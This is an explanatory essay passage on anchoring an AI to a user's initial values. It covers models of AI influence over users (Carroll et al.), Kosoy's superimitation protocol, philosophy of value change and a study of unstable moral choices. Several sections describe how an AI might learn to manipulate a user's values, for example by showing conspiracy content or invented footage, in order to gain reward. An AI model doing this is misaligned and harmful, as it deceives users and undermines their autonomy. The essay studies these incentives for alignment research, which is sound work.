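# Frozen values and the moral growth a user would endorse

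## Fixing a user's values before an AI can influence them

In AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people want, anchoring means making an AI serve its user's values as they were at some point before the AI could affect them. "Values" covers whatever a person uses to judge one outcome better than another, including moral convictions, tastes and long-term aims. People's values change over the years, and an AI they talk to every day may be one cause. If the AI's success depends on what its user ends up wanting, it can succeed either by doing what the user wants or by getting the user to want what it does. Anchoring is a way to prevent the second. The main objection to anchoring is that values the user comes to hold later, even through honest reflection, no longer count in their own right.

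An AI's target is the set of values its designers build it to satisfy, which can be anyone's values from any time. The initial user is the person when the designers fix the values, and the later user is the same person at any time after the AI starts acting. A manipulation channel is any way the AI's actions could change its target, so that it might gain by changing the user instead of serving them.

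### Why changing the user can pay

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with a user named Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant has to go against either her earlier instruction or her later one.

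Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than pressing her to eat well. The assistant will then soothe her, and she will go on eating badly and be satisfied. The case is awkward because her satisfaction is real; the assistant has not forged a rating or tampered with a sensor. Alice ends up approving of how things went, though the same outcome might have horrified her at the beginning.

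An AI can learn to influence its user's values without plotting against the user, because training favours whatever behaviour raises the score. A user's wishes respond to the AI's behaviour in predictable ways, and a system that predicts its environment well enough will come to exploit this.

### A model in which the judge can change

Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each step a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The reward function stays the same throughout, so the user's preferences are fixed by assumption.

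Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward MDP is

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions as before, and $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states that the user can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ takes in anything that affects how the person evaluates a step, so it includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, the value that the person in that frame of mind would put on the AI's taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and ending up in $s_{t+1}$. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the odds of the next state of the world and of the next state of the user together. Influence enters the model through $T$, since what the AI does at one step helps to determine who will be judging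 the next.

When there are several reward functions, "the best policy" may have no settled meaning. If one policy is best under every $R_\theta$ that the user could reach, that meaning is clear. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous, and the designers have to choose which evaluation the AI will maximize. The paper compares eight such choices. Three matter most for anchoring, and each has a rough counterpart in existing practice.

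| Objective | Who judges each step | Total to maximize over $H$ steps | Similar practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user as they are at that step | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | Recommender systems trained on clicks |
| Final reward | The user as they are at the end | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers |
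| Initial reward | The user as they were at the start | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | Learning a user's preferences once, then training an AI to satisfy them |

The initial-reward objective is the simplest form of anchoring. Under the other two objectives, the AI has had a chance to influence the judge.

To say that the AI influenced someone, one has to say compared with what. The comparison that Carroll and colleagues use is a do-nothing policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which takes a null action at every step. Under it the user's cognitive state still moves, as people's minds do, and this gives a probability distribution over the paths that $\theta$ could take. (The same comparison can serve as a rule for which changes of mind should count, a separate use of it.) A policy influences the user if it produces a different distribution over those paths. An objective creates an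 incentive to influence if every policy that is best by that objective does so:

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every optimal } \pi^*$$

Here $\xi^\theta$ is the whole path of cognitive states, $(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$. The condition must hold for every best policy, so if even one of them leaves the user's development as it would have been, the AI has no need to interfere and there is no incentive under this definition. The definition applies whether the influence is good or bad, and whether the AI starts a change or stops one already under way.

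### Bob and the conspiracy content

The paper's simplest case has one state of the world and a user called Bob, who is in one of two cognitive states, natural or influenced. At each step the AI either shows Bob conspiracy content or does nothing. Showing the content puts him in the influenced state, and doing nothing lets him return to the natural one. Bob scores an exposure at −100 in his natural state and +100 in his influenced state.

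Take the real-time objective first, and count doing nothing as zero. The first exposure costs 100, because the Bob who judges it is still natural Bob. Each exposure after that earns 100, because influenced Bob is now the judge. Showing the content at every one of $H$ steps therefore brings in

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

With only one step, the AI loses 100 by exposing Bob. With two steps it neither gains nor loses, so doing nothing is still among the best policies and there is no incentive in the sense just defined. With three or more steps, exposing Bob produces a net gain, and every best policy turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Over ten steps the gain is 800.

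The final-reward objective is even worse, because the influenced Bob judges even the first exposure, so the AI gains from exposing him even with a horizon of one step. The initial-reward objective reverses this result if Bob starts out natural. Each exposure then scores −100 however often the AI repeats it, so three exposures total −300 and the best policy is to leave him alone.

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, deterministic transitions and a change that the user can't undo. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than the best average available without it, the real-time objective creates an incentive to influence the user whenever the horizon is long enough. The difference can be small, so the changed user need only be slightly easier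 to please. Changing the user may reduce the reward at first, but a one-off loss of any size becomes negligible when averaged over enough later steps.

Shortening an AI's planning horizon changes which kinds of influence are rewarded, but it does not remove the incentive to influence users in general. A shortsighted AI would have left Bob alone, but it would still have an incentive to influence users when the reward is immediate. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon would not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Shortsighted systems are also worse at anything that takes planning.

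Carroll and colleagues observe that the same mathematical structure can also describe a case where influencing Bob looks desirable. Suppose the content is mathematics and Bob is a pupil who hates the first lesson and loves the later ones. Then −100 followed by a run of +100s fairly describes good teaching. We can use the model to show that an AI has a reason to change someone, but we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the change is corruption or education.

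The initial-reward objective removes one reason for an AI to influence a user, which is that a changed user would judge it more generously. The AI may still change the user as a means to something the initial user wanted. In the paper's example, a man wants to be a poet, but fulfilling that ambition would make him averse to a poet's life. Lock-in, the entrenchment of whatever values the user started with, can also remain a danger.

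### A protocol that serves only the user's past

The initial-reward objective assumes that somebody can give the AI the function $R_{\theta_0}$. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the reward functions and the ways they change are known. Real designers would have to obtain them, and if the AI is already running while they collect the user's answers, it may be able to affect those answers too.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2023) proposes a way around this problem with a protocol under which the AI works out who its user is and what that person valued before the AI could influence them. Kosoy first called the protocol PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). By 2023 it was called Physicalist Superimitation, and a later edit to the article renamed it Computational Superimitation (COSI).

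As the word "superimitation" in its later names suggests, the protocol makes the AI a superimitator of its user. An ordinary imitator of a clumsy gardener would kill the same plants the gardener kills. A superimitator would observe the gardener's behavior, infer that the goal was to keep the plants alive, and pursue it far more competently.

To fix a user's values before it can influence them, an AI needs a way to represent a time before it existed, and the standard mathematical model of an AI doesn't provide one. In that model, the agent's hypotheses are about what it will observe if it takes a given action. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Kosoy points out that the events that led to such an agent's creation are undefined for it. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the alternative Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel,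 the agent's hypotheses describe the universe from a bird's-eye view. ("Infra-Bayesian" refers to a method of reasoning with whole sets of probability distributions when the agent knows too little to justify a single one.) The agent then looks for the places in that universe where its own source code is running, and tests the hypothesis by comparing the inputs arriving there with what it actually observes. Such an agent can have a theory about the person who switched it on and that person's life up to then.

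Given such hypotheses, the protocol has four parts.

**Detecting agents.** Each hypothesis about the universe implies that certain programs are running in it. Roughly, a program is running if the world would have looked different if the program's output had been different. The AI picks out the running programs that count as agents, meaning that they do well at some reasonably simple goal. PreDCA kept only what Kosoy called precursors, agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. This step leaves many candidates, because the engineer who pressed the start button is a precursor, and so is a neighbour who could have cut the power.

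Kosoy identifies the user by cause and effect. For example, an AI might start up in a room with one person, who can read everything it prints on a terminal, while the AI can see much of what the person does through a camera. The two affect each other quickly and directly, and no other agent interacts as closely with the AI during its early history, so that person is the user. The AI rejects any hypothesis about the universe that contains no such agent or more than one. Kosoy assumes a single user for simplicity and leaves the extension to groups open.

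**Inferring a utility function.** A utility function assigns a number to every outcome according to how good it is, and the AI has to find the one that best explains the user's behaviour. There is a well-known trap here. Any behaviour at all is perfect by the standard "do exactly what this person does", so a bare search for the best fit would return that useless answer. The protocol avoids it by charging for complexity. In the PreDCA version, the score of a candidate utility function $U$ is in essence

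$$-\log_2 \Pr_{\pi}\big[\,U(\pi) \ge U(\pi^*)\,\big] \;-\; K(U)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the policy the person follows, $\pi$ is a policy drawn at random with simple ones more likely, and $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. The first term is large when few random policies would score as high as $\pi^*$ under $U$. The second term is a penalty for the complexity of $U$.

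Suppose that only one random policy in about a million ($2^{20}$) would do as well as a certain woman does at keeping her family fed, and that the goal "keep the family fed" takes 12 bits to write down. The goal's score is its fit minus its length, or 20 − 12 = 8 bits. Only her own policy satisfies the goal "do exactly what she does", and the chance of drawing that policy at random is about $2^{-K(\pi^*)}$, so the fit is about $K(\pi^*)$ bits. But writing down this goal means writing down her entire policy, which also takes about $K(\pi^*)$ bits, so its score is close to zero, below that of the sensible goal. Subtracting length should also keep the AI from treating every slip as something she intended, since a goal that includes losing her keys on Tuesdays is longer than one that doesn't. The 2023 version has a related measure, which scores a goal together with the starting beliefs that would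 make the behaviour sensible.

The causal analysis that identifies the user also finds when the AI begins to affect them. The AI superimitates the user only as they were up to that point, so that, according to Kosoy, it has no perverse incentive to modify them. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across its surviving hypotheses, using the utility function of the user in each hypothesis.

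The last part makes this a proposal for anchoring, because it puts the AI's target in the past, where the AI's actions have no effects. The AI would gain nothing by destroying records of the initial user or planting false ones, because its objective refers to the person and not to the records. Tampering wouldn't change who that user was and would only make it harder for the AI to find out. Other people could still mislead the AI with false evidence, but that is a different problem from the AI having a reason to mislead.

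### A whole policy, not a list of opinions

Kosoy notes that agents in this framework are programs, so even when the AI counts only the user's past, it still has access to the user's entire policy. A policy is a function from every possible history of observations to an action, so it includes what the user would do in situations that never came up. The AI therefore has more to consult than a questionnaire filled in on the day of installation, which matters for the objection that fixed values shut out growth.

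Someone who has never thought about how farms treat animals would leave a questionnaire on the subject blank, but her policy still covers it. The policy includes what she would do after a day in a slaughterhouse, a careful argument from a friend, or a slick and dishonest film. All of this was true of her before the AI arrived, just as a saved copy of a chess program already determines the moves it would make in positions nobody has set up yet.

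This is difficult for the AI because watching people doesn't show what they would have done in other situations. Kosoy lists this as one of the main obstacles to imitating a human. The hope is that a good enough hypothesis about the universe will specify the program that the person is running, and that the AI can use this program to work out what the person would have done.

It also leaves open how the AI would interpret the woman's readiness to be moved by a slaughterhouse. The AI infers a utility function from the user's policy and maximizes that function, rather than carrying out the policy itself. The function might include her readiness as a concern for animals that she already had but had never had occasion to act on, or as a wish to act on better values than her present ones. The inference could also treat it as noise. Access to the whole policy therefore makes it possible for the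 fixed target to include the user's moral growth, but doesn't guarantee it.

### How far the protocol has come

Kosoy describes the approach as "currently informal". The article sets out what the AI is supposed to optimize but gives no algorithm for doing it, so nobody can run the protocol today. The plan is to move from the present sketch to toy models with unrealistic assumptions, then to more realistic models, and finally to a working system.

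*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (2022) questions the framework's test for which programs are running. Suppose one program searches for a proof that a formal system contradicts itself, and another searches for a model showing that the system is consistent. If one succeeds, the other must fail. Imagining a different output for either program therefore means imagining a different world, even if only the other is running, so the test gives the wrong answer. Kosoy replied that a real person also involves a great many other running computations, namely all the person's responses along the way, and that these distinguish a person from a program whose one final output happens to match. The critique also objects that the framework let the AI place only positive value on running a computation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that some experiences are bad. Kosoy considered this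 the framework's biggest problem, and a later edit to Kosoy's article reports a seemingly satisfactory solution.

Kosoy is research lead at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. The posts and papers that followed the 2023 article, up to June 2025, are mostly about the underlying theory of learning, and none is devoted to the protocol. In an undated funding request in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy calls the protocol "one candidate approach". Kosoy hopes that CORAL will one day build a superintelligent system on the protocol or some descendant of it, but only once the theory is much further along and experiments on scaled-down models have confirmed its assumptions.

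The question of frozen values would remain even if the unfinished mathematics all worked. The AI would know exactly what its initial user valued and would have nothing to gain by altering that standard, but the user could still change.

### Ana's two plans

A small example lets us compare the different targets by arithmetic. Ana asks an AI to plan and run her household's meals for the coming years. It can follow plan M, built around meat, or plan V, which leaves meat out. By Ana's initial values, M is worth 10 and V is worth 6. She might come to hold other values that give weight to animals, by which M is worth 2 and V is worth 12. The AI can persuade her to adopt the second set of values, but the time and effort this takes would reduce the value of the outcome by 1. Assume for now that she otherwise keeps her initial values. Assume too that those values give no weight in themselves to following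 whatever she comes to value later.

An AI whose target is Ana's final values and an anchored AI face the same four options and score them differently.

| What the AI does | Score by Ana's final values | Score by Ana's initial values |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone, follows M | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves her alone, follows V | 6 | 6 |
| Persuades her, follows M | 2 − 1 = 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Persuades her, follows V | 12 − 1 = 11 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

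The AI that serves Ana's final values persuades her and follows V, because this scores 11, while leaving her alone and following M scores 10. Its only optimal policy changes her, so it has an incentive to influence her in the full sense. The incentive would persist as long as persuasion lowered the score by less than 2. The anchored AI leaves her alone and follows M, for a score of 10. Persuading her could only lower its score, because her new values wouldn't count toward it.

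The table is the same however the AI persuades Ana. The AI could show her accurate footage of farms or invent some, and if the invented footage persuades her faster, the AI that serves her final values has a reason to prefer it.

That AI also has no leaning towards moral improvement. Suppose V is worth only 8 to the values that give weight to animals, the other figures stay the same, and Ana is coming to those values by herself. If the AI lets her get there, it can score at most 8. If it talks her out of it, which lowers its score by 1, and follows M, it scores 9. The target that gave the AI a reason to convert her now gives it a reason to stop her own moral thinking. In both cases, the AI favours whichever version of Ana is easier to satisfy.

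The comparison between 11 and 10 does rest on the questionable assumption that a point means the same on the later Ana's scale as on the initial Ana's. An AI that adds up its user's scores over time makes that assumption, whether or not anyone can defend it. The anchored AI doesn't need to, because it compares M and V by only one set of values.

In another case with the original figures, Ana changes without the AI's influence. Over a year she reads about farming, visits a farm, argues with a friend and comes to care about animals. An AI that serves her final values would switch to V and deliver 12, with nothing subtracted for persuasion. The anchored AI still compares 10 with 6 because it serves her original values, so it keeps to M, which is now worth only 2 to her.

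## Learning, growth and drift: the ways values change

Ana came to care about animals over a year in which she read about farming, visited a farm and argued with a friend. This could have happened in several ways. She may have learned that hens suffer. She may have noticed that she already objected to cruelty to dogs and had no reason to treat pigs differently. She may have made up her mind about something she had never considered, or the farm visit may have changed her in a way that no argument explains. An anchored AI can follow some of these changes but not others.

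A fixed utility function rules out a change if the user now ranks the options differently but the function, applied to everything now known, still ranks them as before. The table sorts six kinds of change by this test.

| Change | What happens | Does a fixed utility function exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a fact | Beliefs change and values stay the same | No |
| Noticing an inconsistency | The person finds a conflict among their values and gives one up or amends it | Only if the function resolves the conflict differently |
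| Settling an open question | The person forms a view where their values gave no answer | Yes, unless the function happens to contain the same answer |
| Aspiration | The person works to value something new that they only partly understand | Yes, as far as the new value itself goes |
| Transformation | A new kind of experience changes what the person cares about most | Yes, apart from what the person learns from it |
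| Drift | Values change for no reason, evidence or choice of the person's | Yes |

### New facts under old values

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, separates what a person believes from what they value. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the person gives that outcome. New evidence changes the probabilities but not the utility function.

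Suppose that, unlike in the earlier example, Ana disliked animal suffering from the start but thought farm animals hardly suffered. By her values, the meat plan M is worth 10 if they don't suffer and 2 if they do, and the meatless plan V is worth 6 either way. If $p$ is the probability that they suffer, M has an expected utility of $10 - 8p$. At $p = 0.1$ that is 9.2, so M is better. After her reading she puts $p$ at 0.9, which lowers M to 2.8 and makes V better. Her utility function has not changed. An anchored AI that applies her utility function to its own evidence might even switch to V before she does.

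This works only if the function ranks outcomes rather than the means to them. In *Premise one*, part of a series of essays on value change, Nora Ammann (2023) describes someone who wants a yellow box because they believe it contains chocolates. They lose interest when they find out it is empty. An AI that had recorded a desire for chocolate would also stop pursuing the box, but one that had recorded a desire for the yellow box would keep fetching it.

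In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss AI systems that serve a person's informed preferences, meaning what the person would prefer if they knew more. This approach also covers people who are still finding out what they like, and perhaps people who haven't yet thought hard enough about what they value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it a partial solution because it assumes that the person has underlying preferences to discover.

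Some facts are harder to absorb because they break up the concepts a person used to frame their values. The dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, in which Ammann takes part, notes that someone who has to abandon an old picture of the world must also rework any preferences that depended on it. For example, a man who wants doctors to keep his family alive may have always assumed that a beating heart and a working brain go together, but a ventilator can separate them. Once he learns this, no further medical fact will settle which of the two he cared about, because his values left that question open.

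A fixed function usually handles new facts well, so the objection to anchoring has to be based on the other kinds of change.

### Conflicts and gaps

A man might think it wrong to kill dogs for food because they suffer, believe that pigs suffer just as much, and still eat pork untroubled. When he notices the conflict, he can give up pork, decide that suffering was never his real reason, or change his mind about dogs. Any of these would resolve the conflict, so the need for consistency doesn't determine which he should choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about formal systems for moral reasoning, where starting premises can conflict without any of them decisively ruling out the others, leaving several defensible positions.

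A utility function can't represent a conflict like this. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the function would need $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which no numbers satisfy. So anyone who fixes the man's values by fitting a utility function to them must resolve the conflict for him. Anchoring the AI to those values excludes nothing if he later resolves the conflict the same way, but otherwise the AI keeps following a resolution that was never his.

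Gaps in a person's values raise a similar problem. Ammann describes Clara, who thought of honesty as not knowingly saying false things and later came to object to misleading people with true statements as well. She could have refined the value differently, such as by forming a view on white lies or coming to care whether people are honest gladly or only out of duty. Her original idea of honesty didn't determine which of these refinements she would make. Ammann calls Clara's change refinement, as distinct from replacement, where a new value displaces an old one on the same issue, and development, where a person adds a value and keeps the rest, as when someone who prizes courage comes to prize compassion too.

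A utility function assigns every outcome a number, so two outcomes with the same number count as equally good, even if the person hasn't decided between them. Suppose a student can't rank a career in law against one in music. If she valued them exactly equally, a slightly higher salary in law would settle it, because $u(\text{law}) = u(\text{music})$ implies that law with any improvement beats music. Usually a small raise doesn't settle it. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, says that such options are on a par, and that a person can choose between them by committing to one, which creates a reason that did not exist before. If that is right, there was no earlier fact about which career she valued more, and a function that ranks music slightly higher will keep favouring music after she has committed to law.

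### Working towards a value

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard defines aspiration as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new. Aspirants only partly grasp the value they are trying to acquire, so they have to find out what it is while they learn to hold it.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells Callard's main example with two music students, Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get one without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse any shortcut that didn't help her appreciate music. She doesn't love music yet, can't say to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get to the end of a symphony.

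Callard argues that no ordinary reason explains why Jane listens. If Jane said she listened because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming a love of music that she doesn't have. If she said she listened for the grade, she would be no different from Brad. The two reasons together would describe a music lover who is, strangely, taking a music appreciation class. Her present, weak desire for music doesn't explain her behaviour either, because it gives her a reason to satisfy that desire but not to strengthen it. Callard concludes that Jane acts on a proleptic reason, a single reason that reflects both what appeals to her now and the person she is trying to become.

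Callard (2016) argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that learning to value something new cannot be analysed as satisfying the values one already has. This bears directly on anchoring because, if Callard is right, one could not arrive at Jane's reason by extrapolating rationally from her current desires.

Katsafanas agrees that people do this but sees no need for a special kind of reason. He once detested running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. He made himself run, it got easier, and he came to love running for its own sake. He argues that the desires he had at each stage gave him enough reason to go on. Jane can say that she wants to understand why people she respects love music. Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, also accepts that Callard has identified something real but finds her theory more baffling than enlightening.

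Katsafanas may well be right about what explains the first run, but this doesn't rescue the fixed function. The desires that got him running did not include the love of running that he ended up with. Suppose that years later he could get the fresh air, the clear head and the challenge equally well from hiking. A function fixed before his first run would score the two activities the same, while he would now give up a good deal to run. An anchored AI can help an aspirant as far as the initial desires favour the project, but it will give no weight of its own to the value acquired at the end. (This assumes that the initial values don't themselves ask the AI to follow whatever the person comes to value.)

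### Experiences that change the person

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, studies changes that people can't properly assess in advance. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, calls an experience transformative if it both teaches a person what something is like when they could not have found out otherwise (epistemically transformative) and changes their core preferences or their idea of who they are (personally transformative).

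The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses durian, a smelly fruit, to illustrate the epistemic change alone. After trying it, you know what it tastes like and how much you enjoy it. A fixed function can account for that, since someone who values food for the pleasure it gives has learned how much pleasure this one gives. Becoming a parent is Paul's main real-life example of the full transformation. A new parent learns what parenthood is like and also comes to judge it, and much else, by different standards.

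In Paul's hardest case, Dracula offers to turn you into a vampire permanently. Your friend, who used to find the idea of drinking blood gross, has already accepted. He assures you that you will be very happy, but says you have to become a vampire to understand the value of being one. Perhaps vampires have discovered something good that humans can't perceive, or perhaps the bite has twisted their desires. They would recommend the life in either case, so asking more vampires would not help you find out which is true.

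Other philosophers think that Paul exaggerates our ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry, Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience by caring for the sibling. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the experience. Looking in the box is reasonable because you know that the experience is good, even though you don't know what it is like.

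That helps the fixed function up to a point, since it needs only a value for each outcome, not a description. But the box doesn't change people's tastes. When an experience does change people, they rate it by their new standards, and an anchored AI needs a rating by their old ones.

Callard doubts that becoming a parent is such a leap. According to Thomason's review of *Aspiration*, she thinks people who decide to have children have usually been imagining parenthood and watching other people's children for some time, and the decision is one moment in a longer change. If so, much of what Paul calls transformation is aspiration. Whether the change is transformation or aspiration, a fixed function excludes the parent's new values.

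One could respond by including the later person's values in the function. Pettigrew, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, would combine the valuations of a person's past, present and future selves into one weighted function. The parent's values would then count, but the target would no longer be the initial user's values alone. Paul objects that this treats our future selves as if they were other people.

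### Drift

Katsafanas mentions that he once had intense desires to play in sandboxes and, later, to drive fast cars. Those desires went away and others replaced them without his doing anything. These are clear cases of drift, and few people would mind them.

In a case from Derek Parfit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia retells, a young Russian who is a committed socialist will inherit a fortune and fears that he may then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Suppose that at fifty he has lost them and says that he has grown up. He may be right if he weighed the arguments about property and changed his mind. If he gradually lost his ideals because his life was comfortable, this is drift, though he would probably offer the same arguments in both cases.

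Drift can have a causal explanation, as long as it doesn't involve the person's own reasons, evidence or choices. Villiger, following Sharadin, describes a film service that recommends something a viewer only moderately enjoys and then keeps recommending more of the same. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so the viewer's taste moves towards the recommendations. This may feel to the viewer much like Jane's experience in her music class, except that Jane set out to change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add the cases studied by Sen and Nussbaum, in which people adapt their preferences to what is available to them, sometimes under oppression.

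Much of anchoring's appeal is that it protects against drift. But a fixed function equally excludes the values produced by the vampire's bite, those produced by the film service's influence, and Jane's love of music, because none of them was among the initial values. Better information doesn't distinguish these changes either. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, when even a person's informed preferences change through drift, volition or transformation, there is no sense in which the new preferences are more informed or more rational than the old ones. Ammann's next essay tries to distinguish such changes by what makes a change of values legitimate.

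### Did the values change at all?

One could argue that none of this involves new values. On this view, Jane always had a latent love of music that the class brought out, and a new parent discovers what mattered to them all along. If that were true in general, a fixed function inferred well enough would already contain the later values, and anchoring would exclude only mistakes and drift.

Ammann argues that human values are malleable, meaning that they really change over a lifetime. Her main argument starts from the limits of human minds. People do not begin life with a representation of everything they might encounter, so they sometimes meet new situations towards which they have no attitude. To function, they have to form one, and doing so changes their values. She cites modern contraception, space travel and the possibility of artificial wombs, which raise moral questions that earlier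 people did not have to answer.

Ammann's opponents can say that the attitude was already there in latent form. She replies with the example of a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that a state with a monopoly on force is the best protection against violence. Calling the eventual view latent doesn't help anyone predict which it will be. If the outcome depends on what the child lives through, the early inclination did not determine it. Ammann takes the possibility of a different outcome as the mark of genuine value change.

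The argument from novelty claims too much as it stands. People's values can apply to things they have never thought about. If someone objects to suffering wherever it occurs, her view covers artificial wombs as soon as she learns whether they cause any, much as the rules of addition cover numbers nobody has written down. A new situation forces a change of values only if the old values and the relevant facts together leave the matter unsettled. Ammann's mark of genuine change, that it could have gone another way, needs a similar qualification. Ana might never have opened the book that taught her about hens, so her change bears this mark, yet she only learned a fact. The test should be whether the change could have gone differently given the same facts.

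Another version of the denial is that only shallow values change, and that they change to serve deeper values that stay the same. Ammann's example is Garry, who came to love poetry. Perhaps he valued pleasure all along and has merely found another source of it. She objects that one can always invent a deeper value to explain a change after the fact, and that we can't predict whether Garry will take to jazz from the claim that he seeks pleasure. That is a fair objection to a theorist who picks the deeper value afterwards, but a specific claim about Garry can be tested. If he values poetry only as a means to pleasure, he should be willing to swap it for an equally pleasant pill, and if he refuses, he values something besides pleasure in it.

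Latent values would be testable too if we could make copies of people. We could give several copies of Ana the same facts, but in different orders and with different friends to talk to. If they all ended up with the same values, we could reasonably say that she held those values from the beginning. If one became a vegetarian and another a contented livestock farmer, and neither had made an error of fact or logic, then Ana began with tendencies that could develop in more than one direction. Paul describes something in between, in which people discover who they are through an experience and also form themselves in response to it.

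Nobody can run this experiment, but Kosoy's protocol would in principle give the AI the results, because a user's entire policy includes how they would respond to every course of experience. If Ana's responses converge, the AI could treat the point of convergence as what she valued all along. If they diverge, the AI could know them all and still have no basis in her initial values for choosing which later version of Ana to serve.

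### Asking people the same moral question twice

Researchers can at least put the same moral question to real people on different days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features: child dependents, years of life the transplant would add, drinking before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the organ.

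The study ran for up to five sessions of 60 choices each. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't remember them. Two of the six pairs were meant to be easy. In one of these, the transplant would give patient A 15 more years of life and patient B only 10, but the other seven features favoured patient B. In the two pairs with the most trade-offs, four features favoured each patient.

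Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who finished all five took a little over eight days.

For each participant and each repeated pair, the researchers calculated instability, which is how often the person departed from their usual choice of patient. Someone who saw a pair ten times and picked patient A eight times would have an instability of 20%, and the maximum is 50%. On average, participants changed their answers about 6–20% of the time, and less often on the easy pairs. They were also less consistent when a choice was close by their own apparent standards, when they took more features into account and, to a modest degree, when they took longer to decide.

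Keswani and colleagues take these associations as evidence that the instability is more than random noise. But the link with close choices is weak evidence for that, because a constant amount of random error would also flip close decisions more often than clear ones. The measure also counts changes within a single session, which averaged about 22 minutes, and few of those changes seem like moral growth.

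The researchers then fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was small (−0.12). Splitting the participants at the median on both measures gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | Pattern over time |
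|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then relied on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Went on using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

The people who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired and cutting corners, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, as people often do when making a series of unfamiliar choices. The choices look the same in both cases, but as Keswani and colleagues say, an AI should probably ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second.

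The group that was unstable on both measures is harder to interpret than the table suggests, because a person who answers erratically will produce different fitted weights in each session even if their values never change. The researchers also trained a neural network on each person's answers from one session and tested it on that person's later answers, which gives better evidence of real change. For this group, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training in three of the four comparisons. Erratic answers alone would make people hard to predict, but wouldn't make the error rate rise over time. Something about these participants does seem to have changed, though growing fatigue could have caused this as easily as reflection.

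Repeated choices can therefore give some indication, at least for groups, that judgements are moving and not merely fluctuating. They can't show whether the movement is growth or drift. The study also covered only days, and used hypothetical cases judged by people who don't allocate kidneys, so it provides little evidence about the slower changes that Callard and Paul describe. It does show a practical problem for anchoring, because an AI may misread the initial user from a single sitting. If someone gives their less usual answer to a hard question one time in five, an AI that asks once has a one in five chance of anchoring to that answer.

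Keswani and colleagues recommend that researchers collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Reasons would help researchers distinguish a participant who had rethought the importance of dependents from one who had stopped reading the list. They would not settle every case, since people can be sincere but mistaken about why they changed, as Parfit's Russian might be at fifty.

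## The objection that fixed values exclude legitimate change

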